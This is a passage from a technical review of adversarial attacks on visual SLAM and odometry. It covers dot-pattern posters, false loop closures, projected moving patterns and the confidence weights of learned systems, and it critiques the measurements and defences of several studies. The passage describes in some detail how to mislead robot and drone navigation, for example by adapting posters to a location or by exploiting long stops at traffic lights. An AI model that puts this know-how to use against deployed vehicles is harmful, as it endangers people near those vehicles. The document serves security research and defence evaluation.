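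The same poster does harm if it moves or if an identical copy hangs elsewhere. The copy can make two places look alike. This is called perceptual aliasing, and it matters mainly for loop closure.

A repeating pattern in the print affects ordinary tracking. On a grid of identical dots, the descriptor of one dot is nearly the same as its neighbour's, and the program has little besides the predicted position to tell them apart. Only dots near the border have descriptors that include something other than dots. A program that applies a ratio test discards most of the ambiguous dots, so the patch supplies few matches. If the program takes the best candidate instead, it may choose the wrong dot, which is how Chen and colleagues explain the mismatches in their roadside test.

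### A match that is off by one period

Suppose the dots are $s = 5$ cm apart on a wall $Z = 5$ metres away, and the camera faces the wall with a focal length of $f = 460$ pixels. A point at horizontal position $X$ appears at $fX/Z$, so a match to the neighbouring dot is wrong by

$$\Delta u = \frac{f(X+s)}{Z} - \frac{fX}{Z} = \frac{fs}{Z} = \frac{460 \times 0.05}{5} = 4.6 \text{ pixels}$$

The chi-square test at the finest scale rejects errors above $\sqrt{5.99} \approx 2.45$ pixels. If the rest of the scene fixes the camera pose accurately, the wrong match fails the test.

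The limit is looser at coarser scales. Each of ORB-SLAM's image scales is 1.2 times coarser than the last, so the limit is 4.2 pixels at the fourth scale and 5.1 at the fifth, where an error of 4.6 pixels would pass. But at the fifth scale ORB-SLAM has shrunk the image by a factor of about 2.1, which leaves the dots 2.2 pixels apart. The corner test uses a circle 7 pixels across and would find few separate corners. Similarly, beyond 9.4 metres the error drops below 2.45 pixels even at the finest scale, but so does the spacing of the dots.

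The test is much weaker when the pose is uncertain. The program measures errors from where it expects a point, and the expected position may be off. If it is off by $e$ pixels towards the wrong dot, the correct match has an error of $e$ and the wrong one an error of $4.6 - e$:

| Error in expected position | Correct dot | Neighbouring dot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.15 pixels | passes | fails |
| 2.15 to 2.45 pixels | passes | passes |
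| Above 2.45 pixels | fails | passes |

In smooth flight, the expected position is off by around half a pixel, and the system matches the correct dot. A sudden turn can shift the image 5 pixels from the prediction, which is enough for the system to match the neighbouring dot instead. Ordinary repeating patterns are safer because their repeats are farther apart. Brickwork that repeats every 22.5 cm does so about every 21 pixels in the image at the same distance, so the expected position would have to be off by more than 18 pixels to cause a mismatch.

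If the patch supplies most of the matches, a single slip can persist. A drone that flies along the wall at 5 metres per second moves 17 cm between images. After every dot has slipped by one place, the program may compute 12 cm instead. The constant-velocity assumption then predicts another 12 cm for the next image, and the dots fit that prediction. The drone appears to fly at 3.5 metres per second, with almost no reprojection error. In a well-textured scene, the true matches would outnumber the dots, and the program would reject the slipped matches at the first slip.

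RANSAC with a fundamental matrix, which VINS-Mono runs on every image, has a different weakness, because it doesn't constrain where a match falls along the predicted line. When the camera moves sideways, these lines are horizontal, so a match that slips to the wrong dot in a horizontal row still passes the check, and the error goes into the point's estimated depth. With 17 cm between the two views, a dot 5 metres away appears to be 3.9 or 7.1 metres away, depending on the direction of the slip.

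### Errors too small to reject

False matches can also stay below the rejection limit. Antonante and colleagues give an example with three measurements, 0, 0 and 4, of a quantity whose true value is 0. The limit is 2.58. Consensus maximisation accepts all three measurements, because an estimate of 2 lies within 2.58 of each. Truncated least squares, which adds up squared errors but caps each measurement's contribution, rejects the third and returns 0.

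Using a Huber cost followed by a cut-off, as in ORB-SLAM, would also return 0. The first estimate would be 1.29, and the outlier's distance from it, 2.71, narrowly exceeds the cut-off. If the outlier had been 3.8, the procedure would have kept it and returned 1.27.

The same calculation works for a camera. Let a share $q$ of the matches be wrong by $\delta$ pixels in the same direction, with the rest correct. As long as all errors stay below the limit, the estimate is the average, $q\delta$, and the false matches are $(1-q)\delta$ away from it. They survive if this is at most 2.45, so the largest shift they can cause is

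$$m_{max} = 2.45 \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

For $q = 0.3$ this gives 1.05 pixels. The earlier example with 30 false matches out of 100 first settled at the same value, but those matches were 50 pixels off and failed the chi-square test. Here the false matches are 3.5 pixels off, so the test keeps them.

For a wall 5 metres away, a one-pixel shift corresponds to 1.1 cm of sideways motion. The table shows the error after ten seconds, or 300 images, if the system measures each motion only against the previous image.

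| Share of false matches | Largest shift per image | Always the same direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 mm | 25 cm | 1.4 cm |
| 10% | 3.0 mm | 0.9 m | 5 cm |
| 20% | 6.7 mm | 2.0 m | 12 cm |
| 30% | 11.4 mm | 3.4 m | 20 cm |

The limit bounds the error in each image, but not the sum when the errors share a direction. These are upper bounds, though, because they assume that the attacker can hold every false match just below the limit for ten seconds, but a fixed dot pattern produces jumps of a whole period, not chosen fractions of a pixel. The poster is also in view only briefly. At this distance the camera sees about 7 metres of wall, so a drone flying at 5 metres per second passes the poster in 1.4 seconds. In that time, a 3% share adds up to about 3 cm.

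### The defender's reply

ORB-SLAM and VINS-Mono use more than the motion between consecutive images. ORB-SLAM, for example, also matches each image against its local map. Suppose false matches pull the pose 6.7 mm to one side. In the next image, the true landmarks are still at their mapped positions and pull the pose back as strongly as before, so the error stays near 6.7 mm as long as those landmarks remain in view.

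The error grows only when the map changes, because new landmarks inherit the pose error present when the program adds them. If the whole view changes every 1.4 seconds, the map changes about seven times in ten seconds, and the error totals roughly 5 cm instead of 2 metres. The attacker would also need a patch in view each time.

Wide baselines, or large distances between the views that locate a point, strengthen this defence. A landmark seen from keyframes a metre apart has a much more precise position than one seen from two consecutive images, which leaves less room for a false pose. Wide baselines help less with the dots, because at constant speed a dot that slips by one place per image is consistent with a point at a false depth in every view, however far apart the views are. A change in speed breaks this consistency, although in a dense grid another dot may then lie close to the predicted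 position. The clearest contradiction comes from the border of the pattern and the landmarks outside it.

A fixed pattern also has a limited size. A one-metre poster has about 20 dots in a row, so after 20 slips of one dot each, the mapped dots no longer overlap with the printed ones. The error can then continue only if the program has meanwhile added new points at false positions.

These defences all need enough true landmarks outside the patch. On a bare wall, most points in the local map come from the patch, and bundle adjustment can move both the points and the recent keyframes to fit the false motion. A longer history gives little protection if most of it came from the patch.

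For cases where most measurements are wrong, Carlone considers returning a short list of estimates instead of one. If the true matches satisfy a certain statistical condition, at least one estimate on the list is close to the truth with high probability. For the bare wall, where a third of the matches are true, his algorithm would return 30 candidates to reach a success probability of at least 99%. The condition is strict, and in his tests on estimating rotations it held only at outlier rates close to zero. In his experiments, a simplified version of the algorithm nevertheless found good estimates where single-answer methods fail. The vehicle would still have to choose from the list, and on the bare wall the false motion has twice as many supporting matches as the true one.

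## The case for learned and hybrid odometry

On the bare wall, more matches agree with the false motion than with the true one. An estimator could still find the true motion if it had a reason other than the count to distrust the poster. Supporters of learned odometry think a neural network can provide one, because it can use the appearance of a region as well as the agreement between matches. Teed and Deng (2021) write in *DROID-SLAM* that a network should recognise and reject false matches, such as those on a large moving object.

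Researchers working on learned and hybrid odometry have mostly been concerned with accidental failures. Teed, Lipson and Deng (2022) argue in *Deep Patch Visual Odometry* that earlier systems fail too often for uses such as autonomous vehicles, typically because of moving objects, lost features and poor convergence. How much a network also helps against an attacker depends on its role in the system and the checks around it.

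### TartanVO: from flow to motion

*TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) uses two networks in sequence. The first estimates the optical flow between two consecutive images, producing 17,920 flow vectors for a 640 × 448 image. The second takes the flow and outputs the camera's rotation $R$ and translation $T$.

Wang and colleagues put some geometry into the training. A single camera cannot determine scale, so the training error compares only the direction of the translation:

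$$L_p = \left\| \frac{\hat T}{\lVert\hat T\rVert} - \frac{T}{\lVert T\rVert} \right\| + \lVert\hat R - R\rVert$$

Here $\hat T$ and $\hat R$ are the network's estimates. The second network also receives each pixel's viewing direction, since the same motion produces more flow through a longer lens. The more than 400,000 training images come from the simulated dataset TartanAir.

At run time, TartanVO keeps no map and never checks its motion estimates against the optical flow. When Wang and colleagues trained it for a single type of camera, the viewing directions made almost no difference. Because a geometric method could not work without those directions, the researchers concluded that the network had learned "a very different algorithm".

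### DROID-SLAM and DPVO: learned matches inside bundle adjustment

DROID-SLAM stores a pose for every keyframe and a depth for every block of 8 × 8 pixels, and improves both in rounds. It first uses the current poses and depths to predict where each block of image $i$ should appear in image $j$. A network then compares learned features around that position and outputs a correction, along with confidence weights for its horizontal and vertical parts. Finally, bundle adjustment changes the poses and depths to fit the corrected positions $p^*_{ij}$:

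$$E = \sum_{(i,j)} \left\| p^*_{ij} - \Pi\left(G_{ij}\,\Pi^{-1}(p_i, d_i)\right) \right\|^2_{w_{ij}}$$

$\Pi^{-1}$ uses the inverse depths $d_i$ to place the blocks $p_i$ in space, $G_{ij}$ moves them into the other camera's view, and $\Pi$ projects them into its image. The subscript $w_{ij}$ means that each error counts in proportion to its confidence weight. In the next round, the network also receives the errors left from this one.

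The bundle adjustment is differentiable. It solves linear equations, so the training program can compute how a small change in any correction or weight would change the pose. Teed and Deng train the network on errors in the poses and the resulting flow, without labeling matches as true or false. The network learns to give little weight to matches that would make the pose less accurate.

DPVO, the system in *Deep Patch Visual Odometry*, works the same way with far fewer matches. It takes 96 small patches at random positions in each image and tracks them through neighbouring images, with confidence weights between 0 and 1. It optimises the last ten keyframes and drops older ones. *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (2024) adds loop closure, which DPVO lacks.

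### MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM: 3D reconstruction first

*MASt3R-SLAM* (Murai, Dexheimer and Davison, 2024) builds on MASt3R, a network that takes two images and outputs a 3D position for every pixel of both, in the coordinate system of one camera. MASt3R-SLAM matches pixels by taking each 3D point from one image and looking for the pixel in the other whose viewing ray points most nearly towards it. It drops matches whose two 3D points lie far apart and refines the rest with learned features.

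The program then finds the pose that minimises the angles between matched rays, weighting each match by the network's confidence and using a Huber cost. Murai and colleagues prefer angles to distances because the predicted depths are often inconsistent, and a point at the wrong depth may still lie in the right direction. For loop closure, the program retrieves keyframes that look similar, runs the network on each pair and accepts pairs with enough matches.

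VGGT is a related network that takes many images at once, but about 60 images fill the memory of a 24 GB graphics card. *VGGT-SLAM* (Maggio, Lim and Carlone, 2025) therefore splits the video into submaps of, for example, 32 keyframes. For each submap, VGGT outputs the camera poses and a depth and confidence for every pixel. VGGT-SLAM then discards points whose confidence is below 25% of the average.

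Neighbouring submaps share one image, so each pixel of that image has two predicted 3D positions. RANSAC, with samples of five points, finds the transformation that aligns the two sets of positions. The transformation has 15 parameters because an uncalibrated camera can leave position, rotation, scale, stretch, shear and perspective undetermined. A final optimisation joins all submaps. A later version, VGGT-SLAM 2.0, also combines VGGT's predictions with a global optimisation, according to *Stereo Visual Odometry with In-the-Loop Geometric Feed-Forward Models Towards Dense Metric Mapping* (2026).

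The table compares the five systems with ORB-SLAM3.

| System | What the network supplies | Geometric checks that remain | Geometric checks that are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TartanVO | Flow and motion | None | All |
| DROID-SLAM | Match corrections and weights | Bundle adjustment over all keyframes | Descriptor limit, RANSAC, Huber cost, chi-square test |
| DPVO | The same, for 96 patches per image | Bundle adjustment over ten keyframes | The same, and loop closure |
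| MASt3R-SLAM | 3D points, features, confidence | 3D distance limit, Huber cost, minimum number of matches | Descriptor limit, RANSAC, chi-square test |
| VGGT-SLAM | Depths, poses, confidence | RANSAC between submaps, joint optimisation of submaps | Matching between different images, reprojection error |

### Why this might help against an attacker

A system that doesn't look for corners won't place more points on a print than its share of the image area. The one-metre poster from the earlier example covers 2.8% of the image. DROID-SLAM, which divides a 512 × 384 image into 3,072 blocks, would place about 86 of them on the poster, and DPVO would place about 3 of its 96 patches there. If the poster hung on an otherwise bare wall, a corner detector would put most of its keypoints on the poster.

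Many researchers also valued dense matching for its redundancy, since a few wrong matches matter less among thousands. Teed and colleagues argue that dense matching is unnecessary. On EuRoC, a set of indoor drone recordings, their sparse system, DPVO, had an average error of 10.5 cm, against 18.6 cm for DROID-SLAM without its global optimisation. Choosing the positions to track at random even worked better than using corners chosen by ORB or by the learned detector SuperPoint. These tests used ordinary recordings, without deliberately false matches.

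Confidence weights matter more to the argument. With the bare wall's 150 true and 300 false matches, a plain average would include two thirds of the poster's false shift. If the network gave the poster's matches a weight of 0.05 and the true matches 0.9, the false share would fall to 10%. A network could also learn that clouds or grids of identical dots are unreliable, even when their matches fit the estimated motion perfectly.

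Learned systems also lose track less often in blurred or featureless images. Wang and colleagues ran ORB-SLAM five times on each of 16 difficult TartanAir recordings. On nine of them, it never tracked 80% of the path, while TartanVO produced a complete path for all 16. However, on one recording that ORB-SLAM did finish, its error was 4 cm and TartanVO's was 26 cm. Losing track matters for security because ORB-SLAM is easiest to mislead then and at start-up. The evidence that learned systems do better in low light is weaker. In tests by Hefny and colleagues, night combined with fog raised the errors of both learned and classical systems.

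Finally, developers can retrain a network against a known attack, while a classical system needs someone to invent a new rule. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between training and test errors shrank steadily as they raised the number of training images from 20,000 to 400,000. Training DPVO takes three and a half days on one graphics card. Computing a seven-step PGD attack for every batch would make training take about eight times as long, or four weeks. The protection would probably be partial, though, as it was for the CIFAR10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

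### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

The table gives results on two sets of indoor recordings, using a single calibrated camera and no inertial sensor. Maggio and colleagues list the TUM RGB-D figures, and *FoundationSLAM* (2025) lists those for ETH3D-SLAM, which includes fast camera motion.

| | ORB-SLAM3 | DROID-SLAM | MASt3R-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM RGB-D: recordings completed | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
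| TUM RGB-D: average error | not given | 3.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| ETH3D-SLAM: average error | 13.5 cm | 17.1 cm | 8.6 cm |
| ETH3D-SLAM: area under the curve | 16.7 | 22.3 | 23.9 |

ORB-SLAM3's difficulty is completing the recordings. On two of the four TUM recordings it finished, its errors of 1.7 and 0.9 cm are about as low as those of the learned systems. In Murai and colleagues' ETH3D tests, the average error covers only completed recordings, while the area under the curve rises with the number of recordings a system finishes accurately. If *FoundationSLAM* follows the same convention, that explains how DROID-SLAM can have a larger average error than ORB-SLAM3 but a much better area under the curve.

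Learned systems also succeeded more often than the geometric ORB-SLAM3 on 360-degree video. In *360DVO* (2026), ORB-SLAM3 succeeded on 46% and 68% of runs in two sets of recordings, DROID-SLAM on 90% and 100%, and DPVO on all runs in both.

However, learned systems aren't always the most accurate. *HyVGGT-VO* (2026), which combines classical odometry with VGGT, reports a test in which ORB-SLAM3 had the lowest average translation error, 12.6%, against 20.1% for HyVGGT-VO. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) reports that MASt3R-SLAM was the most accurate on one group of drone recordings but did poorly over uniform valleys, while DPVO was unstable throughout that group. DROID-SLAM never failed outright but drifted on large areas, so a high completion rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

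### The objection: who checks the network?

The confidence weight is a network output, so an attacker can target it. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 matches were wrong by 50 pixels, and ORB-SLAM's procedure found the correct answer. On the same matches, a weighted least-squares solver would be off by 1.2 pixels if the network gave the true matches a weight of 0.9 and the false ones 0.05. If an attacker swapped the weights, the solver would be off by 44 pixels.

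DROID-SLAM and DPVO have no fixed cut-off for removing false matches. Their networks can lower the weights of these matches in the next iteration, but this correction is also learned. In MASt3R-SLAM, the Huber cost limits each match's influence, but the limit rises with the match's confidence.

Differentiable bundle adjustment makes these weights trainable, but it also lets an attacker compute how each pixel affects the final pose, which ORB's threshold decisions don't allow. The attacker may not need to guess the parameters, since developers have published trained weights for DROID-SLAM and DPVO, which *Failure or Drift?* (2026) uses in its tests.

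Random patch positions offer less protection than they seem to, because a well-trained network gives the 93 patches on the bare wall very little weight. If each of those gets a weight of 0.01 and each of the three patches on the poster gets 0.9, the poster accounts for 74% of the total weight.

It is an open question how easily an attacker could manipulate the weights in practice. The papers that introduced these systems report accuracy on ordinary recordings and do not test attacks on the weights.

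Another part of the objection is that a network which outputs motion directly has no separate check that the motion fits the scene. This is true of TartanVO. If a patch distorts the flow, the second network turns the distorted flow into a motion, and no later step can reject it. The patch attack by Nemcovsky and colleagues fits this explanation. Because TartanVO's flow is available, a developer could add a partial check by fitting a motion to the flow with RANSAC and comparing it with the network's output. A network that goes straight from images to motion, such as DeepVO, provides no flow for this check.

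This part of the objection is only partly right for hybrids. Even with only two views, bundle adjustment in DROID-SLAM and DPVO has one constraint per match to test the motion, so false matches that fit no rigid scene leave residual errors. An attacker therefore has to produce matches that agree on a false motion, as he would against ORB-SLAM, or raise the weights of matches that already agree on one.

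The checks in MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM are less independent. MASt3R-SLAM's distance limit compares two sets of 3D points that the network produced together, so an error common to both sets passes the check. In the high-altitude drone tests, MASt3R-SLAM accepted a loop between two images taken 191 metres apart, with about twice the required share of matches. VGGT-SLAM's RANSAC compares two predictions for the same image. If at least 43% of the points are correct, there is a 99% chance that at least one of its 300 five-point samples contains no wrong points, but it cannot detect a mistake that VGGT makes both times. Maggio and colleagues acknowledge that errors consistent within a region can act as "adversarial outliers" and produce a wrong transformation.

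Other hybrids, such as GCN-SLAM, keep more of the classical system. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) describes a version of ORB-SLAM3 with learned optical flow and uncertainty. Retaining more classical checks reduces the harm an attacker can do by manipulating the network's output. However, a geometric back end that can reject false matches still cannot replace missing true ones, as GCN-SLAM's loss of tracking under attack suggests.

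## Experiments with misleading textures against ORB-SLAM

Chen and colleagues developed the dot pattern from their roadside test into a complete attack called AoR ("Adversary is on the Road"), which hides the dots in advertising posters. They tested it on five classical systems, using a car, a wheeled robot and four public driving datasets.

### Posters with a dot pattern

The attacker has grey-box access. He knows which SLAM system the vehicle runs but not its internals, and he can't see its camera images. But he can rent or buy the same kind of vehicle and film the place beforehand.

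A neural network blends the dots into an ordinary advertisement. Its training keeps the large shapes close to the advertisement's while moving the fine texture towards the dots. A second network then adapts the texture to the chosen place, using images the attacker recorded there in different weather and light.

The five systems are ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3, DynaSLAM, pl-SVO and SVO Pro. DynaSLAM extends ORB-SLAM2 by removing moving objects from the images. pl-SVO and SVO Pro belong to the SVO family, which combines features with direct comparison of pixel brightness.

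The car, a BMW X3, drove courses of 20 to 80 metres in five places, with precise satellite positioning as the reference. The robot drove 5 to 20 metres in each of five indoor places. For the public recordings, the researchers pasted 80-by-80-pixel patches into the images, warping the patches to imitate perspective.

The table shows the root mean square error of ORB-SLAM3, in metres.

| Test | Place or recording | Without posters | With posters | Ratio |
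|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Campus | 10.17 | 14.40 | 1.4 |
| Car | Rural area | 13.92 | 25.40 | 1.8 |
| Car | Warehouse | 11.51 | 20.19 | 1.8 |
| Car | City centre | 9.92 | 14.22 | 1.4 |
| Car | Parking garage | 7.55 | 13.09 | 1.7 |
| Robot | Corridor | 1.52 | 7.02 | 4.6 |
| Robot | Office | 1.37 | 3.26 | 2.4 |
| Robot | Library | 2.59 | 5.81 | 2.2 |
| Robot | Classroom | 1.46 | 5.96 | 4.1 |
| Robot | Shopping mall | 2.19 | 4.77 | 2.2 |
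| Recording | KITTI 07 (city) | 3.37 | 14.50 | 4.3 |
| Recording | RobotCar (city) | 8.11 | 15.24 | 1.9 |
| Recording | 4Seasons (countryside) | 3.22 | 11.59 | 3.6 |
| Recording | Complex Urban (rated as rural) | 9.30 | 31.05 | 3.3 |
| Recording | 4Seasons (parking garage) | 1.60 | 8.37 | 5.2 |

The other four systems also did worse in every test. Across all five systems, tracking was lost in 13 of the 75 attacked runs: three with the car, three with the robot and seven on the recordings. ORB-SLAM2 and pl-SVO each lost track four times. ORB-SLAM3 never lost track in these runs, but it did under attack in a separate test in heavy rain. It can start a new map after a loss, which may hide some failures.

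DynaSLAM's ability to remove moving objects did not help. On KITTI 07 its error rose from 3.25 to 23.20 metres, the largest relative increase in the study. Chen and colleagues describe this as an error of "up to 713%", which means 7.1 times the clean error, or an increase of 614%. The failure is unsurprising, because a roadside poster does not move.

### Size, position and tuning

Posters 76 or 102 cm wide caused large errors in ORB-SLAM3. Posters 51 cm wide had much less effect, even when several together covered as much area as a larger one. Adding posters generally raised the error. Posters beside the road caused larger errors than posters straight ahead, because objects at the roadside move through the view faster.

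Posters that were not adapted to the place affected the results only slightly. Chen and colleagues explain that the camera may not select the corners of such posters at all. Adapting the posters made the attack 60% more effective on average. The attacker therefore needs a recording of the place, and a poster designed for one street may do little in another.

Further tests varied the light, weather and traffic. Without posters, ORB-SLAM3's error ranged from 2.59 metres in sunshine to 13.20 metres among more than ten moving objects. With posters, the error was between 14 and 16 metres in seven of the eight conditions in which ORB-SLAM3 kept tracking. The posters added less than a metre to the error among the moving objects.

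One demonstration showed how the error affected a robot's driving. The robot had to drive 8.5 metres along a corridor 2 metres wide, using ORB-SLAM3 to navigate. Without a patch, it drove straight to its goal. With a 30 cm patch on a rubbish bin, the estimated map curved and the robot turned into the wall. The researchers give no success rate for this test.

### Problems with the measurements

The errors without posters are large for such short courses. ORB-SLAM3 was off by 13.92 metres on a rural course of at most 80 metres, which is at least 17% of the distance. Drift on easy recordings is usually about 1%.

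A simple comparison shows how large this is. Suppose a car drives a straight course of length $L$ at a steady speed, and the odometry reports no motion at all. After alignment, its absolute trajectory error is

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{12}}$$

This gives an error of 23 metres for 80 metres of driving and 5.8 metres for 20 metres. In the library, pl-SVO and SVO Pro had errors of 7.29 and 7.58 metres before any attack, so a system that never moved could have scored better. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they aligned the paths. If they only matched the starting points, these figures would be 46 and 12 metres, and the errors before the attack would still be large.

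The same formula may explain why the errors under attack cluster around 14 metres, the error a motionless estimate would produce on a 50-metre course. Two of the reported examples fit this explanation. In the corridor, the estimate stayed in one place while the robot moved, and on another KITTI recording the estimated car stopped after 35 metres. Matches that slip from dot to dot can make a vehicle appear to slow down.

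The poster's small size is harder to explain. From 10 metres away, a 102 cm poster covers about 0.7% of the image in the camera from the earlier examples. The pasted patches cover about 1.4% of a KITTI image (roughly 1,240 by 376 pixels). If 1.4% of the matches are false and stay just below the rejection limit, they can shift each pose by at most 1.5 mm when the landmarks are 20 metres away. Over the 40 seconds of the KITTI attack, these shifts add up to at most 0.6 metres, whereas ORB-SLAM3's error grew by 11 metres.

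Heading errors could account for more. The same false matches could turn the estimated heading by up to 1.7 degrees in 40 seconds, which would put a car several metres off course over the next few hundred metres. But reaching that limit would require every false match to bias the heading in the same direction for the full 40 seconds, and a grid of identical dots doesn't do this. ORB-SLAM may have placed a disproportionate number of keypoints on the posters, or a few bad estimates may have damaged the map. A count of the poster matches that survived each filter would settle the question, but the study doesn't include one.

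A pasted patch also acts as a moving object, whatever its texture, if it shifts slightly against the real scene from one image to the next. The study includes no run with an ordinary advertisement pasted in the same position, so it can't separate the effect of the dots from the effect of the pasting. The car and robot tests don't have this flaw.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues tested the premise that random features do no harm by changing the brightness of randomly chosen pixels in consecutive images. ORB-SLAM2's map was unaffected, but the detector rarely selected the changed pixels as keypoints. The test is therefore mainly evidence about the corner detector, because RANSAC and bundle adjustment received hardly any false matches to reject.

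All five systems are classical, so the study can't show whether a learned system would have done better or worse on the same posters.

### A defence based on texture

Chen and colleagues also built a defence that relies on the dots making a poster's texture denser than its surroundings, even when a person sees only an advertisement. It converts each image into a map of local contrast and passes the map to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal examples. The defence treats regions that the network reconstructs badly as abnormal.

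After an alarm, the system changes how it weighs its matches. For a match with a reprojection error of $e$ pixels, the new cost is

$$\rho(e) = c^2 \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{c^2}\right)$$

where $c$ grows with the reliability of the feature. The match's weight in the optimisation is then $c^2/(c^2+e^2)$. With an error of 2 pixels, a reliable feature with $c = 2$ has a weight of 0.5, while a suspect one with $c = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.06. Features in dense regions should count as unreliable, so the poster loses influence.

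The published definition contradicts this aim, because it makes reliability rise with the density of the surrounding features, which would give dense features more weight. Either the definition or the formula must be the wrong way round. Even if this were corrected, the formula would do little against false matches that have already pulled the estimate into agreement with them, because a match with no error has a weight of 1 whatever its reliability.

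In a test on 100 real driving scenes, the defence raised an alarm in 36 of the 38 scenes with an attack and in none of the 62 without one, although the clean scenes included ordinary billboards and pedestrians. With only 62 clean scenes, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

On KITTI 07, the defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's error under attack from 14.50 to 4.15 metres, close to the 3.37 metres measured on clean input. On Complex Urban, it reduced the error from 31.05 to 12.89 metres, compared with 9.30 metres on clean input. No system lost track while the defence was running.

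The results from the real places are less clear, because the errors under attack don't match those in the main experiment. In the parking garage, pl-SVO's error is 21.51 metres in one table and 4.09 in the other. ORB-SLAM2's error is 16.15 metres in the first table and 7.23 in the second, and the lower figure is almost the same as its error without posters in the first table. These may be different runs or courses, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

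Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade the defence with patches that look more like normal surroundings. They expect the defence to learn from new attacks, but they did not test it against an adaptive one.

### Why clusters of false points often fail

A later study of ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM explains why unadapted posters are weak. In *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Deng and colleagues write that these systems often discard false points that lie close together in one patch, because they spread keypoints over the image, filter outliers and check rotation.

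The rotation check uses the orientation that ORB assigns to each corner. When the camera rolls, all corners turn by about the same angle. ORB-SLAM sorts its matches into twelve 30-degree groups by change in angle and keeps the three fullest. A false match with a random angle has a one-in-four chance of passing. But if a printed picture only shifts sideways, its corners don't turn, and the false matches fall into the same group as the true ones.

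Xu and colleagues also write that an attacker must change a majority of the matches to shift the pose significantly. They tested the principle in software on a KITTI recording of a car waiting at a junction. When they moved a random subset of the features slightly to the right over 50 consecutive images, the estimated path clearly departed from the true one.

In the real world, an attacker can't alter points all over the image. The researchers' method therefore searches a recording of the route for places where most map points lie close together, with 60% as one of its thresholds. They consider scenes with features spread across the whole view unsuitable for all four of the attacks they studied. This supports defenders of geometric odometry, since the assessment comes from people trying to break it.

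Bundle adjustment is another obstacle because it can correct a false pose when the next keyframe arrives. Xu and colleagues therefore look for long intervals without new keyframes. At a red light lasting 60 to 90 seconds, a camera recording ten images a second produces 600 to 900 images from nearly the same position.

They also tested a small robot that used ORB-SLAM3. A projector showed a large tree on a wall and held the image still until ORB-SLAM3 had added the tree's corners to its map. When the tree then moved to the right, the estimated position shifted sideways, and the robot hit a wall while trying to correct for the shift. The rule that three keyframes must see a point did not prevent this, because the tree had stayed still long enough to satisfy it.

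Another attack only hides true points. On a KITTI motorway recording, one object covered seven of 16 matches, so the system stopped normal tracking and searched for its position. In the physical version, a second robot carrying white paper drove in front of the first, and recovery took about 12 seconds. Outlier rejection can't help because all the remaining matches may be correct.

Xu and colleagues ran each attack 20 times on each dataset. Success depended on the scene. Hiding points was easy in a dark hall where most of the map points lay on bright windows, but harder in recordings where the points were scattered. The attacks require a predictable route, and the study covers only systems that track sparse features.

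### False loop closures

An attack on loop closure makes two distant places look alike, rather than pushing the estimate a little in each image. If the system accepts the match, the error can be as large as the distance between the places.

*SoK* (2022), a survey of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, describes a test of misleading textures on ORB-SLAM2. The researchers added relatively small objects and patches with many corners to a T-junction to make it resemble a target stretch of straight road. This produced 34 matched keypoints, enough to meet ORB-SLAM2's loop-closure requirements. When the vehicle reached the junction, ORB-SLAM2 moved the vehicle's estimated position to the straight road.

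RANSAC is unlikely to prevent this. If the same objects are arranged the same way in both places, their matches fit a single transformation, just as they would if the vehicle had really returned.

*Perceptual Aliasing++* (Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues, 2022) had already demonstrated false loops. According to Xu and colleagues, a simple patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks and caused false loop closures indoors. Those checks are much stricter than those in ordinary tracking, so the result is a counterexample to the idea that strict geometric verification is sufficient. Chen and colleagues object that people can easily notice the images in this attack. That matters on a public street but may matter less in a warehouse at night.

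Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with their robot in an outdoor corridor with large white walls. They put a whiteboard with the same mosaic pattern in two places. When the robot reached the second place, ORB-SLAM3 closed a false loop and continued as if the robot were still in the first. The white walls had few points that ORB-SLAM3 could have used to reject the match. The attack was harder on recordings made in a single hall because the researchers found few similar places there.

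Place recognition, the step that proposes loop candidates, is also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* includes an attack that copies data from the system's stored reference images into the current view. The experiments change features in software, so they show that an attacker can corrupt the proposed candidates, but not that a printed pattern could.

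Preventing ORB-SLAM from detecting a true loop takes less effort. Xu and colleagues placed a traffic cone and a patterned whiteboard in front of white walls between a robot's first and second visits, which changed the place's appearance enough that the robot missed the loop. They expect many such failures to be temporary, since later keyframes offer more chances to detect the loop. *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* found that, even without an attacker, ORB-SLAM often misses a large fraction of the loops in the KITTI and TUM RGB-D recordings.

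Stricter thresholds would reject some false loops but also more true ones. Perceptual aliasing produces many false measurements that agree with each other, and *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018) includes this correlation in the estimator. If ten keyframes in one corridor all match ten in another, the solver can then reject the matches together instead of counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence. The paper deals with places that look alike naturally, so it leaves open how the method would perform against an attacker who knows how it groups the matches.

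### A moving picture that fills the view

Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, projected a video of a moving pattern in front of the camera instead of using a stationary poster or whiteboard. They called this the Phantom Path attack and tested it on ORB-SLAM3.

When a camera moves sideways past a flat wall, every point on the wall shifts by the same amount in the image. A picture that slides across the wall at the same speed in front of a motionless camera produces the same shifts. All the matches on the picture fit a single motion, so the Huber cost does not reduce their weight and the chi-square test does not remove them.

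The pattern must also have corners and not repeat in ways that confuse matching. Black and white fractal noise, a random pattern with detail at several scales, gave about 10 million corner detections in 900 images, and an artistic pattern gave 1.4 million. A checkerboard gave none because the corner test needs an arc of nine pixels in a row, and where four squares meet, the test circle alternates between black and white arcs of about four pixels. With the checkerboard, ORB-SLAM3 usually failed to start.

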